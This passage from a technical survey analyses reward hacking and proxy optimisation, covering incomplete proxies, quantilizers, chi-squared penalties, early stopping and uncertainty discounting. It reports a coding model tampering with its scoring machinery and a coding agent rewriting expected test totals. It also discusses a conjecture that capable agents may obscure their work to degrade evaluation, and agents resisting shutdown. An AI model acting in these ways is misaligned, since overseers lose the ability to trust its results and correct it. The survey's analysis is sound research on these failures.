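Suppose the cleaning robot's reference policy cleans each room with probability one half, which is worth 1.5 on average. The best policy for the proxy (1, 1, 0) always cleans the attic and bedroom, so it is worth at least 2. That proxy passes the lenient test, although it fails the strict one once the robot can use probabilities. The best policy for (1, 0, 0) might clean only the attic, which is worth 1, so that proxy still fails. The 2025 paper proves that, under its assumptions, the proxies it repairs with feedback pass the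 lenient test. But the test covers only the policy that the proxy ranks highest, and training often doesn't reach that policy.

### Leaving out things that matter

A hackable proxy can mislead, but its hackability does not establish how much damage it can do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines that damage for one common kind of proxy, which covers only some of the things people care about.

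In their model the state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A person's utility U rises strictly with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises strictly with every attribute. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on fewer than L of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot then changes the world step by step through feasible states until the proxy approaches its maximum. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

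If the world reaches a stable state under this process, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly without affecting the proxy, then spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy had not yet reached its maximum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at 6 each, for a utility of 16. Resources are left over at first, and optimising the proxy can raise utility close to its maximum of 20, which requires all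 four to be 5. If optimisation continues, revenue and engagement end at about 7.07 each and the others at 0, for a utility of about 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and utility eventually fell in every case.

The loss in this example is limited because no attribute falls below zero. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) uses a smaller example to show how the loss can grow. True utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the resource constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the proxy counts only happiness. If beauty can't go below 0, the robot ends with x at about 4.25 and a total of about 4.25. If beauty can fall to −100, the robot ends with x at about 4.32 and a total of about −95.7. Compared with the first case, it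 gives up 100 units of beauty for less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, because the proxy gives beauty no weight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's central theorem gives the condition under which optimising any fixed incomplete proxy leads to an arbitrarily large loss of utility, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. The necessary and sufficient condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy C(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that moving ever further in any direction eventually exhausts the available resources or takes utility below u. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each further unit adds less utility or uses more resources, so a trade that was worthwhile at first becomes a bad one.

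When returns don't diminish, an incomplete proxy can be safe to optimise without limit. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy counts only y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up lets it gain a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the trade always increases true utility.

### How much does the theorem explain?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee a loss unless some attribute can fall far enough. If the happiness example starts at (2, 2) and beauty can't go below 0, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, yet compressing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, and the robot still ends in a bad state.

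He proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature that the proxy omits is above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Because optimisation drives omitted features to their minimum, optimising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The happiness example meets this condition if it starts from (3, 3), where the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but not if it starts from (2, 2). Actual Balance is easier to apply than compactness, since people need only judge whether they would accept losing all of something in exchange for any feasible amount of what they measure. A university department, for instance, might ask whether any number of publications would make up for none of them being significant.

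The gap between the best possible outcome and the proxy's outcome also indicates how much a better objective is worth. In the happiness example the gap is about 2.4. If the effort of finding and maximising the true utility would reduce utility by less than that, it beats maximising the proxy. But Neth's results, like the theorem they refine, concern only where optimisation ends and don't predict how soon the losses begin.

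A more basic objection is that the model's conclusion depends on trade-offs it assumes from the start. In the model, every attribute uses up resources, so each competes with all the others. In practice, many good things occur together. A recommender that made its community miserable would probably lose users and then revenue. A real agent also can't set each attribute separately, because each action it takes affects many at once. The more attributes a proxy covers, the harder it becomes to raise all of them while lowering one it leaves out.

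This is a good reason to doubt that today's incomplete proxies must lead to disaster, but it is weaker protection against more capable systems. Two attributes often occur together because nobody has found an easy way to get one without the other, and a stronger search is more likely to find one. Whether this ends badly depends on whether designers improve their proxies faster than systems learn to produce one attribute without the other, and the theorem doesn't settle that.

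In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) centre their argument on capability. They study fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, and compare two baselines. The first is a policy chosen with no information about the world or what the designers want, such as an untrained network controlling a robot, which will probably fall over and lie there. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designers want, and so might rearrange the world into an arbitrary pattern. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these baselines.

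They give conditions under which virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent below the threshold. To prevent this, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. The argument assumes that nearly all the outcomes a very capable agent could bring about are worth little to people, and that the present state is worth much more. Someone who thinks that even such an agent would find it hard to separate the things people value would reject this assumption.

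### Protecting what the proxy leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two changes to their model that prevent the loss. The simpler change makes the robot keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the proxy is the person's utility with those attributes held fixed, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is hard to do in practice. The robot has to hold fixed all the attributes that the designers left out because they couldn't list or measure them.

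Alternatively, the person can change the proxy as the world changes. At regular intervals, they check the current state and keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the robot might destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the next check. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately.

To get a better guarantee, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to pay for gains in the proxy. The person then builds each proxy from the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

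sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from using a little more of the resources on it. In the happiness example, suppose x is 1 and y is 4. A small amount of resources produces eight times as much x as y, so x is the right proxy for now. Once both reach 3.32, their sensitivities are equal and trading one for the other no longer helps, so the person switches the robot off. Each proxy is reliable only near the state for which the person chose it. The robot must therefore change the world slowly compared with the person's reactions, and it must not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective.

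With both safeguards, each proxy includes the most and the least sensitive attributes, the robot holds all the others fixed, and the process reaches the best possible state.

Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires knowing the true utility function and measuring every attribute, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He considers a less demanding strategy he calls "chill optimization", in which people choose the best proxy they can, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when things get worse. This doesn't guarantee the best outcome or even an improvement. It also fails if the damage appears late, if something else is causing the decline or masking it, or if the AI system resists being switched off. But people can often tell that things are getting worse long before they can write down what they value, so this is the more realistic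 of the two ways to update a proxy.

### Where an agent puts its effort

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the same problem in employment, where an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them well. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI systems and conclude that some distortion is inevitable whatever the training method.

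In their version, the quality of an output has N dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. The agent divides a limited budget of effort B among them, with diminishing returns on each. The designers give dimension i the weight wᵢ, and the evaluation covers only K dimensions, where K is less than N, with reward weights rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with these weights:

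- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it leaves out

The *alignment gap*, λ, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the designers' goals, drives the agent's behaviour. At 0 the agent optimises only for the designers' goals, and at 1 it optimises only for the score.

Take two dimensions that the designers value equally, with weights of 1, and let the evaluation measure only the first, with a reward weight of 1. The budget is 1, the alignment gap is 0.5, and the quality of each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5, so it maximises

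√e₁ + 0.5√e₂, where e₁ + e₂ = 1

With square roots, the agent's best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.25, so it spends 0.8 on the measured dimension and 0.2 on the other. The designers get √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.342, compared with 1.414 from an even split.

This is a loss of about 5 per cent, far from the arbitrarily bad outcomes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. With an alignment gap of 0.1, the loss would be about a tenth of one per cent. With a gap of 1, the agent would ignore the unmeasured dimension, and the designers would get a value of 1. The loss can be much larger when the evaluation misses more. If it measured only one of a hundred equally valued dimensions, an agent that cared only about the score would produce a tenth of the possible value.

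In the two-dimension example, giving the agent more effort to spend still helps the designers. With four times the effort, it keeps the same split and produces twice the value. The shortfall persists, but the target doesn't decouple from the true goal, because the two keep rising together.

Two of the assumptions behind the conclusion are open to dispute, although Wang and Huang describe their axioms as ones that no alignment researcher should find deniable.

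One axiom is that evaluation always omits a dimension. They argue that a finite signal can't carry all the information in a quality with more dimensions, and that a single overall score is the extreme case because it compresses everything into one number. That is true, but the agent doesn't need all the information. If the score in the example were the sum of the two qualities, it would be one number for two dimensions, and the agent would still split its effort evenly. The proof relies on some dimension having no weight in the reward, which doesn't follow from the score having fewer dimensions than the quality. Building a score with the right weight on everything is very hard, but that is a claim about what evaluators can do in practice, and the axiom doesn't prove it.

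The other is that the alignment gap is greater than zero. If it were zero, the agent would do what the designers wanted however little they measured. Wang and Huang require that an agent respond to evaluation, since otherwise training would be pointless. However, a system could in principle learn the designers' goal from scores during training and then behave the same whether or not anyone was scoring it. Wang and Huang treat λ as a quantity to estimate by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation, so whether it is ever close to zero is an empirical question.

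The distortion also shrinks when effort on a measured dimension improves an unmeasured one. For example, careful reasoning may make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang accept this but argue that some distortion remains as long as an unmeasured dimension is not perfectly tied to the measured ones.

They propose using the ratio of the agent's weight to the designers' weight to predict, before deployment, which qualities a system will neglect. The ratio is useful for ranking dimensions. But they also claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its ratio is below 1, and the two-dimension example contradicts this. With a reward weight of 0.8, the measured dimension has a ratio of 0.9 but still gets about 76 per cent of the effort, because the other dimension's ratio is only 0.5.

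Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as agents gain tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so do many pairs of tools, because the agent has to combine them correctly. If every pair adds one, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. A team that can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover about 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. The count alone doesn't determine the harm, since many of the new dimensions may hardly matter. But with so many more to cover, an evaluation that was adequate for a simple assistant may miss a lot in an agent with many tools.

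They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will turn from gaming the evaluation to degrading it, by producing work that is harder to assess, without touching the evaluator's code. Below some threshold of capability, an agent would gain more from doing real work than from obscuring it, but above the threshold the returns on real work would have diminished so much that it would gain more from obscuring. Just past the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the designers worse off, which would be decoupling in the full sense.

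Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this conjecture. In the model behind their main result, removing a dimension from the evaluation lowers the maximum value the agent can achieve, judged by its own weights. In their example, the agent can reach 1.414 when both dimensions are measured but only about 1.118 when one is. The agent therefore has no reason to hide anything unless weaker evaluation brings it some separate gain, as the conjecture assumes. Such gains are easy to imagine, for instance when a reviewer gives the benefit of the doubt to code that is too complicated to follow. The conjecture is plausible where obscurity raises scores, but not where evaluators mark down whatever they can't check.

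### What the theorems leave open

Designers can restrict what the agent can do, for example to a short list of approved plans. The theorem about equivalent rewards assumes a set of policies in which every small adjustment is available, so it doesn't apply to such a list. Some infinite sets without an open subset also allow safe simplified proxies, although Skalse and colleagues show that others don't. Using a list makes the agent less flexible, and someone still has to check that the proxy ranks the plans on it acceptably.

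Another option is to limit the optimisation, because none of the results implies that a little optimisation does harm. In the recommender example, utility rises before it falls, and Marklund and colleagues find the most value at an intermediate level of capability. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a planning horizon within which an agent can use an imperfect model without a serious reversal. Two ways to limit optimisation are quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best, and penalties for straying from a reference policy.

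The theorems about omitted attributes concern a proxy that stays fixed, so they don't apply when designers keep revising it. But the designers must notice the damage in time and still be able to change the objective. Methods that learn the goal from people during use extend this idea of revising the objective.

Finally, designers can avoid maximising a reward at all. Skalse and colleagues mention one possibility, imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do. Marklund and colleagues group it with objectives that judge actions directly instead of their outcomes. Imitation loses much of the appeal of optimisation, since a system that copies people can't easily find a cure that no person knows how to find. For learned rewards, Skalse and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, using the reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying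 it. The designers then rely on their tests of the finished policy, so the proxy no longer has to be safe at every level of optimisation.

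## Can pursuit be confined to the circumstances in which the proxy is valid?

Designers usually know where a proxy has worked, because they have checked that it agrees well enough with people's judgements on ordinary outputs or on the behaviour of a system they already trust. They know very little about how it performs elsewhere. They can therefore keep the agent near the behaviour on which they checked the proxy, instead of looking for a proxy that is valid everywhere. They might restrict the agent's options, subtract a penalty from its objective when it strays, or stop the optimisation early. Each method needs a trusted baseline, and each gives up some of what an unlimited search could have found.

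### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The designers start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as one based on how likely a person is to take each action. The agent ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. If q is 1, the agent copies the trusted distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximiser.

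Suppose a baseline picks uniformly at random from a thousand plans, one of which does harm of 1 while the rest do none. Its expected harm is 0.001. If the proxy wrongly ranks the harmful plan first, a maximiser always chooses that plan. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top ten, so it chooses the harmful plan with probability 0.1.

The general bound follows from one fact. The top fraction has a total baseline probability of q, so restricting the choice to it multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/q. If p(a) is the baseline probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the harm, which can't be negative, then

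E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a) = E_p[c]/q

With q = 0.01 and a baseline harm of 0.001, the expected harm is at most 0.1, and the example reaches this bound. The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, so the bound holds however wrong the proxy is.

According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. A rule that chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the baseline does would break the bound if all the baseline's harm came from that action. A safe rule must therefore choose each action a with probability at most p(a)/q, where p(a) is the baseline's probability of choosing it. The highest-scoring such rule gives the top-ranked actions their maximum probability, in order, until the probabilities add up to 1.

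The right q depends on how much harm the baseline does. Suppose scores follow a standard normal distribution, an option's true worth is its score minus its harm, and the baseline's average harm is 0.01 in the same units.

| Fraction q | Average score | Largest possible expected harm | Guaranteed expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
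| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

Selecting more strongly, by lowering q, helps at first, but the average score rises slowly while the harm term grows in proportion to 1/q. *When to use quantilization* compares quantilizing with imitation and full optimisation. It concludes that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions do much better than imitation, and recommends imitation otherwise.

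A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training a quantilizer an open problem. Designers can get the same guarantee without training by drawing N options from the baseline and keeping the one with the highest score. That option's harm can't exceed the total harm of all N, which averages N times the baseline's. This "best-of-N" selection therefore has the same bound on expected harm, with N in place of 1/q, but it takes a lot of computation when N is large.

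### Bad baselines and coordinated harm

The bound is the baseline's harm multiplied by 1/q. The Qwen Team's coding model tampered with the scoring machinery in 8.25 per cent of attempts. If that model were the baseline, a q of 0.1 would allow tampering in up to 82.5 per cent of attempts, and a q of 0.05 would set no limit, because the bound would exceed 100 per cent.

Human behaviour isn't automatically a safe baseline. MIRI warns that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If one ordinary action in a million causes a loss of a million units, the baseline's expected harm is 1 unit per action, and a 0.01-quantilizer could raise it to 100 units. A low rate of harm is also hard to confirm, because designers would need about 3,000 harmless trials in a row to be 95 per cent confident that harm occurs less than once in a thousand.

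Repeated choices create another problem, because a sequence of individually normal actions can be very abnormal as a whole. Suppose a harm requires three particular choices in a row, and the baseline makes each with probability 0.001, so it makes all three once in a billion runs. A 0.01-quantilizer that treats each choice separately might make each with probability 0.1, and so make all three once in a thousand runs, a million times as often. For a q-quantilizer making n choices this way, the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ.

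Quantilizing over complete plans restores the factor of 1/q, but the agent then gains much less. Suppose a plan covers 100 days, each with an independent standard normal score. An agent that picks from the top 1 per cent every day averages 2.67 a day, while one that picks from the top 1 per cent of complete plans averages only 0.27, because very few plans score well on most days.

A quantilizer might also hand its task to a maximiser, since that is an effective way to get a high score. The bound covers this action too, so if the baseline almost never delegates to a maximiser, the quantilizer rarely will.

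### A proxy that agrees with the goal on familiar ground

A quantilizer limits harm but doesn't guarantee improvement, because its bound holds even if the proxy is worthless. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, assumes that the proxy is informative about the reference policy's behaviour. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), restates their definition and builds on it.

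Run the reference policy and record the states and actions it visits. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over those visits. The proxy is *r-correlated* with the true reward if

E_ref[P·T] = r, with r > 0

This condition puts no limit on the proxy's errors in situations the reference policy never visits.

If the proxy reward P and the true reward T are standardized and have correlation r, then P = rT + √(1 − r²)·ε, where the error ε has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with T. When a new policy gets a higher average proxy reward, part of the rise may be true improvement and part may come from visiting situations where the error is high. Guaranteeing true improvement therefore requires a limit on how much the average error can rise.

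Let L be the number of times more often π visits a given state and action than the reference policy does. The average error under π is E_ref[(L − 1)ε]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of E_ref[(L − 1)²], which is the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². Rearranging gives a lower bound on true improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations:

E_π[T] ≥ (1/r)·(E_π[P] − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)

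Chi-squared (χ²) divergence is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits. The more common *KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence* is the average of log L over the new policy's visits. Both are zero when the two policies make the same visits, but χ² grows much faster when L becomes large somewhere. The bound uses χ² because correlations and standard deviations are calculated from averages of products and squares. A similar bound using KL would need the further assumption that large errors are exponentially rare.

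Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), which maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ². The χ² term compares how often the policies visit each state and action, not just which actions they choose in a given state. This matters because small changes in individual choices can together lead to very different situations, as they do when an agent quantilizes repeatedly.

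### Why a KL penalty can fail

Suppose the reference policy reaches some situation once in a million visits, and a new policy reaches it once in a hundred. The ratio L is then 10,000, which adds about 100 to χ² but only about 0.09 to the KL divergence. If the proxy reward is 1,000 too high in that situation and accurate elsewhere, the error's standard deviation under the reference policy is only 1. But the new policy's average proxy reward rises by 10 with no gain in true reward. The square root of χ² is also about 10, so the bound allows for this error. A KL penalty would need a coefficient of more than 100 to cancel it.

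Kwa and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, yet are worth hardly more than the base policy. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a policy could copy the base policy 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise choose options with an error above a million. Its average proxy score would rise by at least about 1,000. The base policy picks such options with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and the natural logarithm of 10¹⁸ is about 41.4, so the KL divergence would be at most 0.001 × 41.4, or about 0.04. Choosing even rarer options even less often can make the score higher and the divergence smaller.

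This doesn't work when the error is normally distributed, because the logarithm then grows with the square of the error and each further unit of score requires more KL than the last. Kwa and colleagues show that with light-tailed errors, loosening the KL penalty can yield arbitrarily high true utility. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. Their theorem about heavy-tailed error is therefore more a warning about future sources of reward than an explanation of failures in those models.

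The χ² bound also has a weakness, because the designers have to know r. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it by having someone judge the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's visits. In the one-in-a-million example, a sample of 10,000 visits has about a 1 per cent chance of including the overrated situation. If the sample misses it, the proxy looks perfect, the estimated r is 1, and the penalty, which is proportional to √(1 − r²), disappears. If the error varies as much as the true reward, the actual r is about 0.71.

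### Training against the worst plausible goal

ORPO penalises distance while optimising one proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy, find the one under which the policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible on that. For any policy, the worst case has an exact formula:

worst E_π[T] = r·E_π[P] − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − E_π[P]²)

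The first term is the part of the proxy gain that the correlation guarantees. The second is the most that errors can take away. The subtraction under the root removes the part of the change in behaviour that directly raises the proxy, since the first term already accounts for it. If r is 0.8, the policy scores 1 on the proxy and χ² is 1.5, true improvement is at least 0.38. With the same r and proxy score but a χ² of 4, the worst case is a loss of 0.24. If the policy visits anything the reference policy never visits, true improvement has no lower bound, because the correlation does not constrain rewards there.

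They tested this "max-min" method on five simulated tasks. The table gives rewards in standard deviations, with the reference policy at 0. The worst-case figures leave out runs that entered situations the reference policy never visited.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed instead of commuting time | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
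| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose | Patient cost instead of a glucose measure | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | Bonus for reaching a sprinkler | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | A much smaller model as judge | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min method has a better worst case than ORPO on every task, since that is what it optimises. On the true reward, it does better than ORPO on two tasks and worse on three. ORPO's worst case is poor partly because its implementation undertrains the network that estimates L. With more training, ORPO's worst case on the tomato task improves to −1.09, which is better than max-min's.

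Both methods usually improve on the reference policy, but neither guarantees an improvement, because every worst case in the table is below zero. A floor 268 standard deviations below the reference policy would do little to reassure a traffic authority.

To get a more useful lower bound, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. A version of the method that uses this assumption guarantees an improvement of 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic. But those figures are based only on the features in the proxy. With the features that the true reward uses, including commuting time and political cost, the worst cases fall to −0.12 and −0.17. The positive guarantees therefore depend on the designers having listed every feature that matters, which designers with an incomplete proxy have not done.

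The results also depend heavily on the choice of r. The experiments tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of the four tasks other than the language model. In 23 of the 36 cases, the max-min policy earned less true reward than the reference policy. On traffic it beat the reference policy only with r at 0.3 or 0.4. ORPO was sensitive too, and on the tomato task it fell below the reference policy at all nine corresponding settings. Liu and colleagues choose the r that gives the best worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. The resulting policy beat the reference policy on all four tasks, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to set r.

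### Stopping before the true reward turns down

Designers can also let the agent optimise the plain proxy and stop it before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains when that fall begins, using the same geometry as the theorem on unhackable proxies. The visit counts of the available policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

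Suppose an assistant can spend up to ten hours in total, x on writing and y on checking. The proxy is 2x + y and the true reward is x + 2y. Starting from zero, gradient ascent on the proxy adds two hours of writing for each hour of checking. The proxy and the true reward both rise until the ten hours are used up, at 6.67 hours of writing and 3.33 of checking, where the true reward is 13.3. After that, only replacing checking with writing can raise the proxy. Each hour replaced adds 1 to the proxy and takes 1 from the true reward, which falls to 10 when no checking is left.

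Until training reaches a boundary, following any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward also increases the true reward. Once training has to move along a boundary, the true reward can start to fall. Each new boundary turns the path further from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall more likely as optimisation continues.

The stopping rule depends on θ, the largest angle that the designers think could separate the proxy from the true reward. A path at an angle φ to the proxy could be at an angle of up to φ + θ to the true reward. If this sum exceeds 90 degrees, the true reward might be falling, so the assistant should stop. This happens when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. In the example, sin θ is 0.6 and the steepest gain is 2.24, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains only 0.71 per unit along the wall, so the assistant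 should stop when it reaches the wall.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases without the rule, and in none with it. However, stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops as soon as any true reward within the angle would fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the assistant's proxy had been perfect, stopping at the wall would have lost 3.3 of a possible 20. And if θ is too small, the agent may do as badly as it would have without the rule.

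They also derive an objective for searching all policies instead of stopping along one path. It rewards the part of a policy's visit counts that points along the proxy and penalises the part at right angles to it. The max-min formula has the same form, with r as the cosine of θ, but it measures change from a reference policy and gives more weight to changes in states that policy rarely visits. Both methods use a belief about how good the proxy is to limit how far to follow it.

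Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, had already drawn rise-and-fall curves for language models. They trained reward models on scores from a "gold standard" reward function, which stood in for human judgement, and optimised language models against those reward models. For best-of-N selection, they fitted the gold score with d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and α and β are constants. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. As Karwowski and colleagues report, the fall was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. A better reward model therefore allows more optimisation, but the designers can't locate the peak from the proxy score alone.

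In the language-model experiment by Liu and colleagues, proxy and true scores also diverged. One of the three trained policies used an ensemble, which combines several reward models to smooth out their individual errors. It had the highest proxy score (−0.17) and the lowest true score (16.12). ORPO's policy had the lowest proxy score (−0.23) and the highest true score (16.51), and max-min's fell in between on both. All three beat the reference policy's true score of 15.97. The differences are small and come from a single task, but they suggest that limiting distance from the reference policy can work better than averaging reward models.

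### Discounting uncertain rewards

Penalties on distance discourage every unfamiliar situation, including good ones. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead discounts an action when there is disagreement about its value:

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimate from several copies of the agent's value function, σ_m is the disagreement among those copies, and σ_h is the disagreement among human annotators. The constants λ, α and β set the size of the discount. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with μ = 4, σ_m = 1 and σ_h = 3 scores 0.8.

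In a grid with three traps that offered a high proxy reward but counted against the true goal, the discounted agent made 274 trap visits, 93.6 per cent fewer than the standard agent's total of about 4,290. But the annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one to give highly variable rewards at the traps, so their disagreement marked the traps by design. In a separate, more informative comparison that removed the annotators' disagreement, disagreement among the value estimates alone cut trap visits from about 16 to 4.

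Other results are weaker than they first appear. The discounted agent's true return was −4.0, better than the standard agent's −19.8 but still negative. The preprint reports a gap of 3.2 between the discounted agent's observed and true returns, but the returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. The formula also favors uncertain actions when values are negative. Dividing −10 by 5 gives −2, so a very uncertain action valued at −10 can outrank one that everyone agrees is worth −3.

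The method assumes that rewards are most wrong where estimates disagree most. This is plausible for situations the agent has rarely seen, but it fails for mistakes that the annotators and the value estimates share, because the method does not discount rewards when the estimates confidently agree on a wrong answer.

### What the baseline has to supply

A baseline can also protect pursuit conditions other than the proxy's validity. If editing the agent's own tests or using other people's passwords is rare in the baseline, a quantilizer will do either at most 1/q times as often as under the baseline, even if nobody wrote a rule against it. This is bounded harm, the weakest of the three ties, because it limits how often the agent breaks a pursuit condition without removing the gain from doing so.

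As with plain imitation, the limit applies to unexpected good outcomes too. If people would find a particular cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in ten billion attempts. A χ² penalty likewise discourages visits to states the reference policy rarely reaches, whether they contain a flaw in the proxy or a discovery. These methods suit tasks that a baseline already does acceptably and the designers want done better. They help much less where no available baseline can do the task, or where the only one available cheats.

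Designers could extend the trusted region in steps, testing an improved policy and then using it as the next baseline. Three rounds with q = 0.1 could multiply the original harm by up to 1,000, so designers would have to measure the harm again after each round. They would also need test cases from each new region, because agreement between proxy and goal in the old region is not evidence of agreement in the new one.

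## Can a measure be built that only real success can raise?

Quantilizers and distance penalties leave a proxy's flaws in place and limit how far an agent can exploit them. A more ambitious approach is to build a measure that the agent can raise only by achieving the goal.

### Every route through the goal

Suppose that in a diagram whose arrows show what directly affects what, one arrow runs from the agent's action to the true goal, another runs from the goal to the measure, and there are no others. The agent can then affect the measure only by affecting the goal. A realistic diagram has many more variables, but every path from the agent's actions to the measure must still pass through the true goal. Random factors may also affect the measure, as long as the agent can't influence them.

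One extra arrow from the action directly to the measure is enough to let the measure decouple from the goal. Suppose a day of real work raises the goal by 1, which in turn raises the measure by 1, while a day spent on the direct route raises the measure by 3 and leaves the goal unchanged. An agent that maximises the measure will spend every day on the direct route. This is causal Goodhart, and the shop's coding agent takes such a route when it rewrites the expected totals.

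The goal box has to contain everything the designers want. If the shop owner puts only "a working checkout" in it, a repair copied from another company's private code counts as using the approved route, because it produces a working checkout.

If the agent can gamble, the measure also has to rise in proportion to the goal. Suppose the measure is the square of the goal. A guaranteed 6 on the goal scores 36 on the measure, while an even chance of 0 or 10 averages 50 on the measure but only 5 on the goal. An agent maximizing the average measure takes the gamble, which is worse for the goal, even though the measure can rise only when the goal does. This is in line with Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable proxies.

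### Causes and signs of skill

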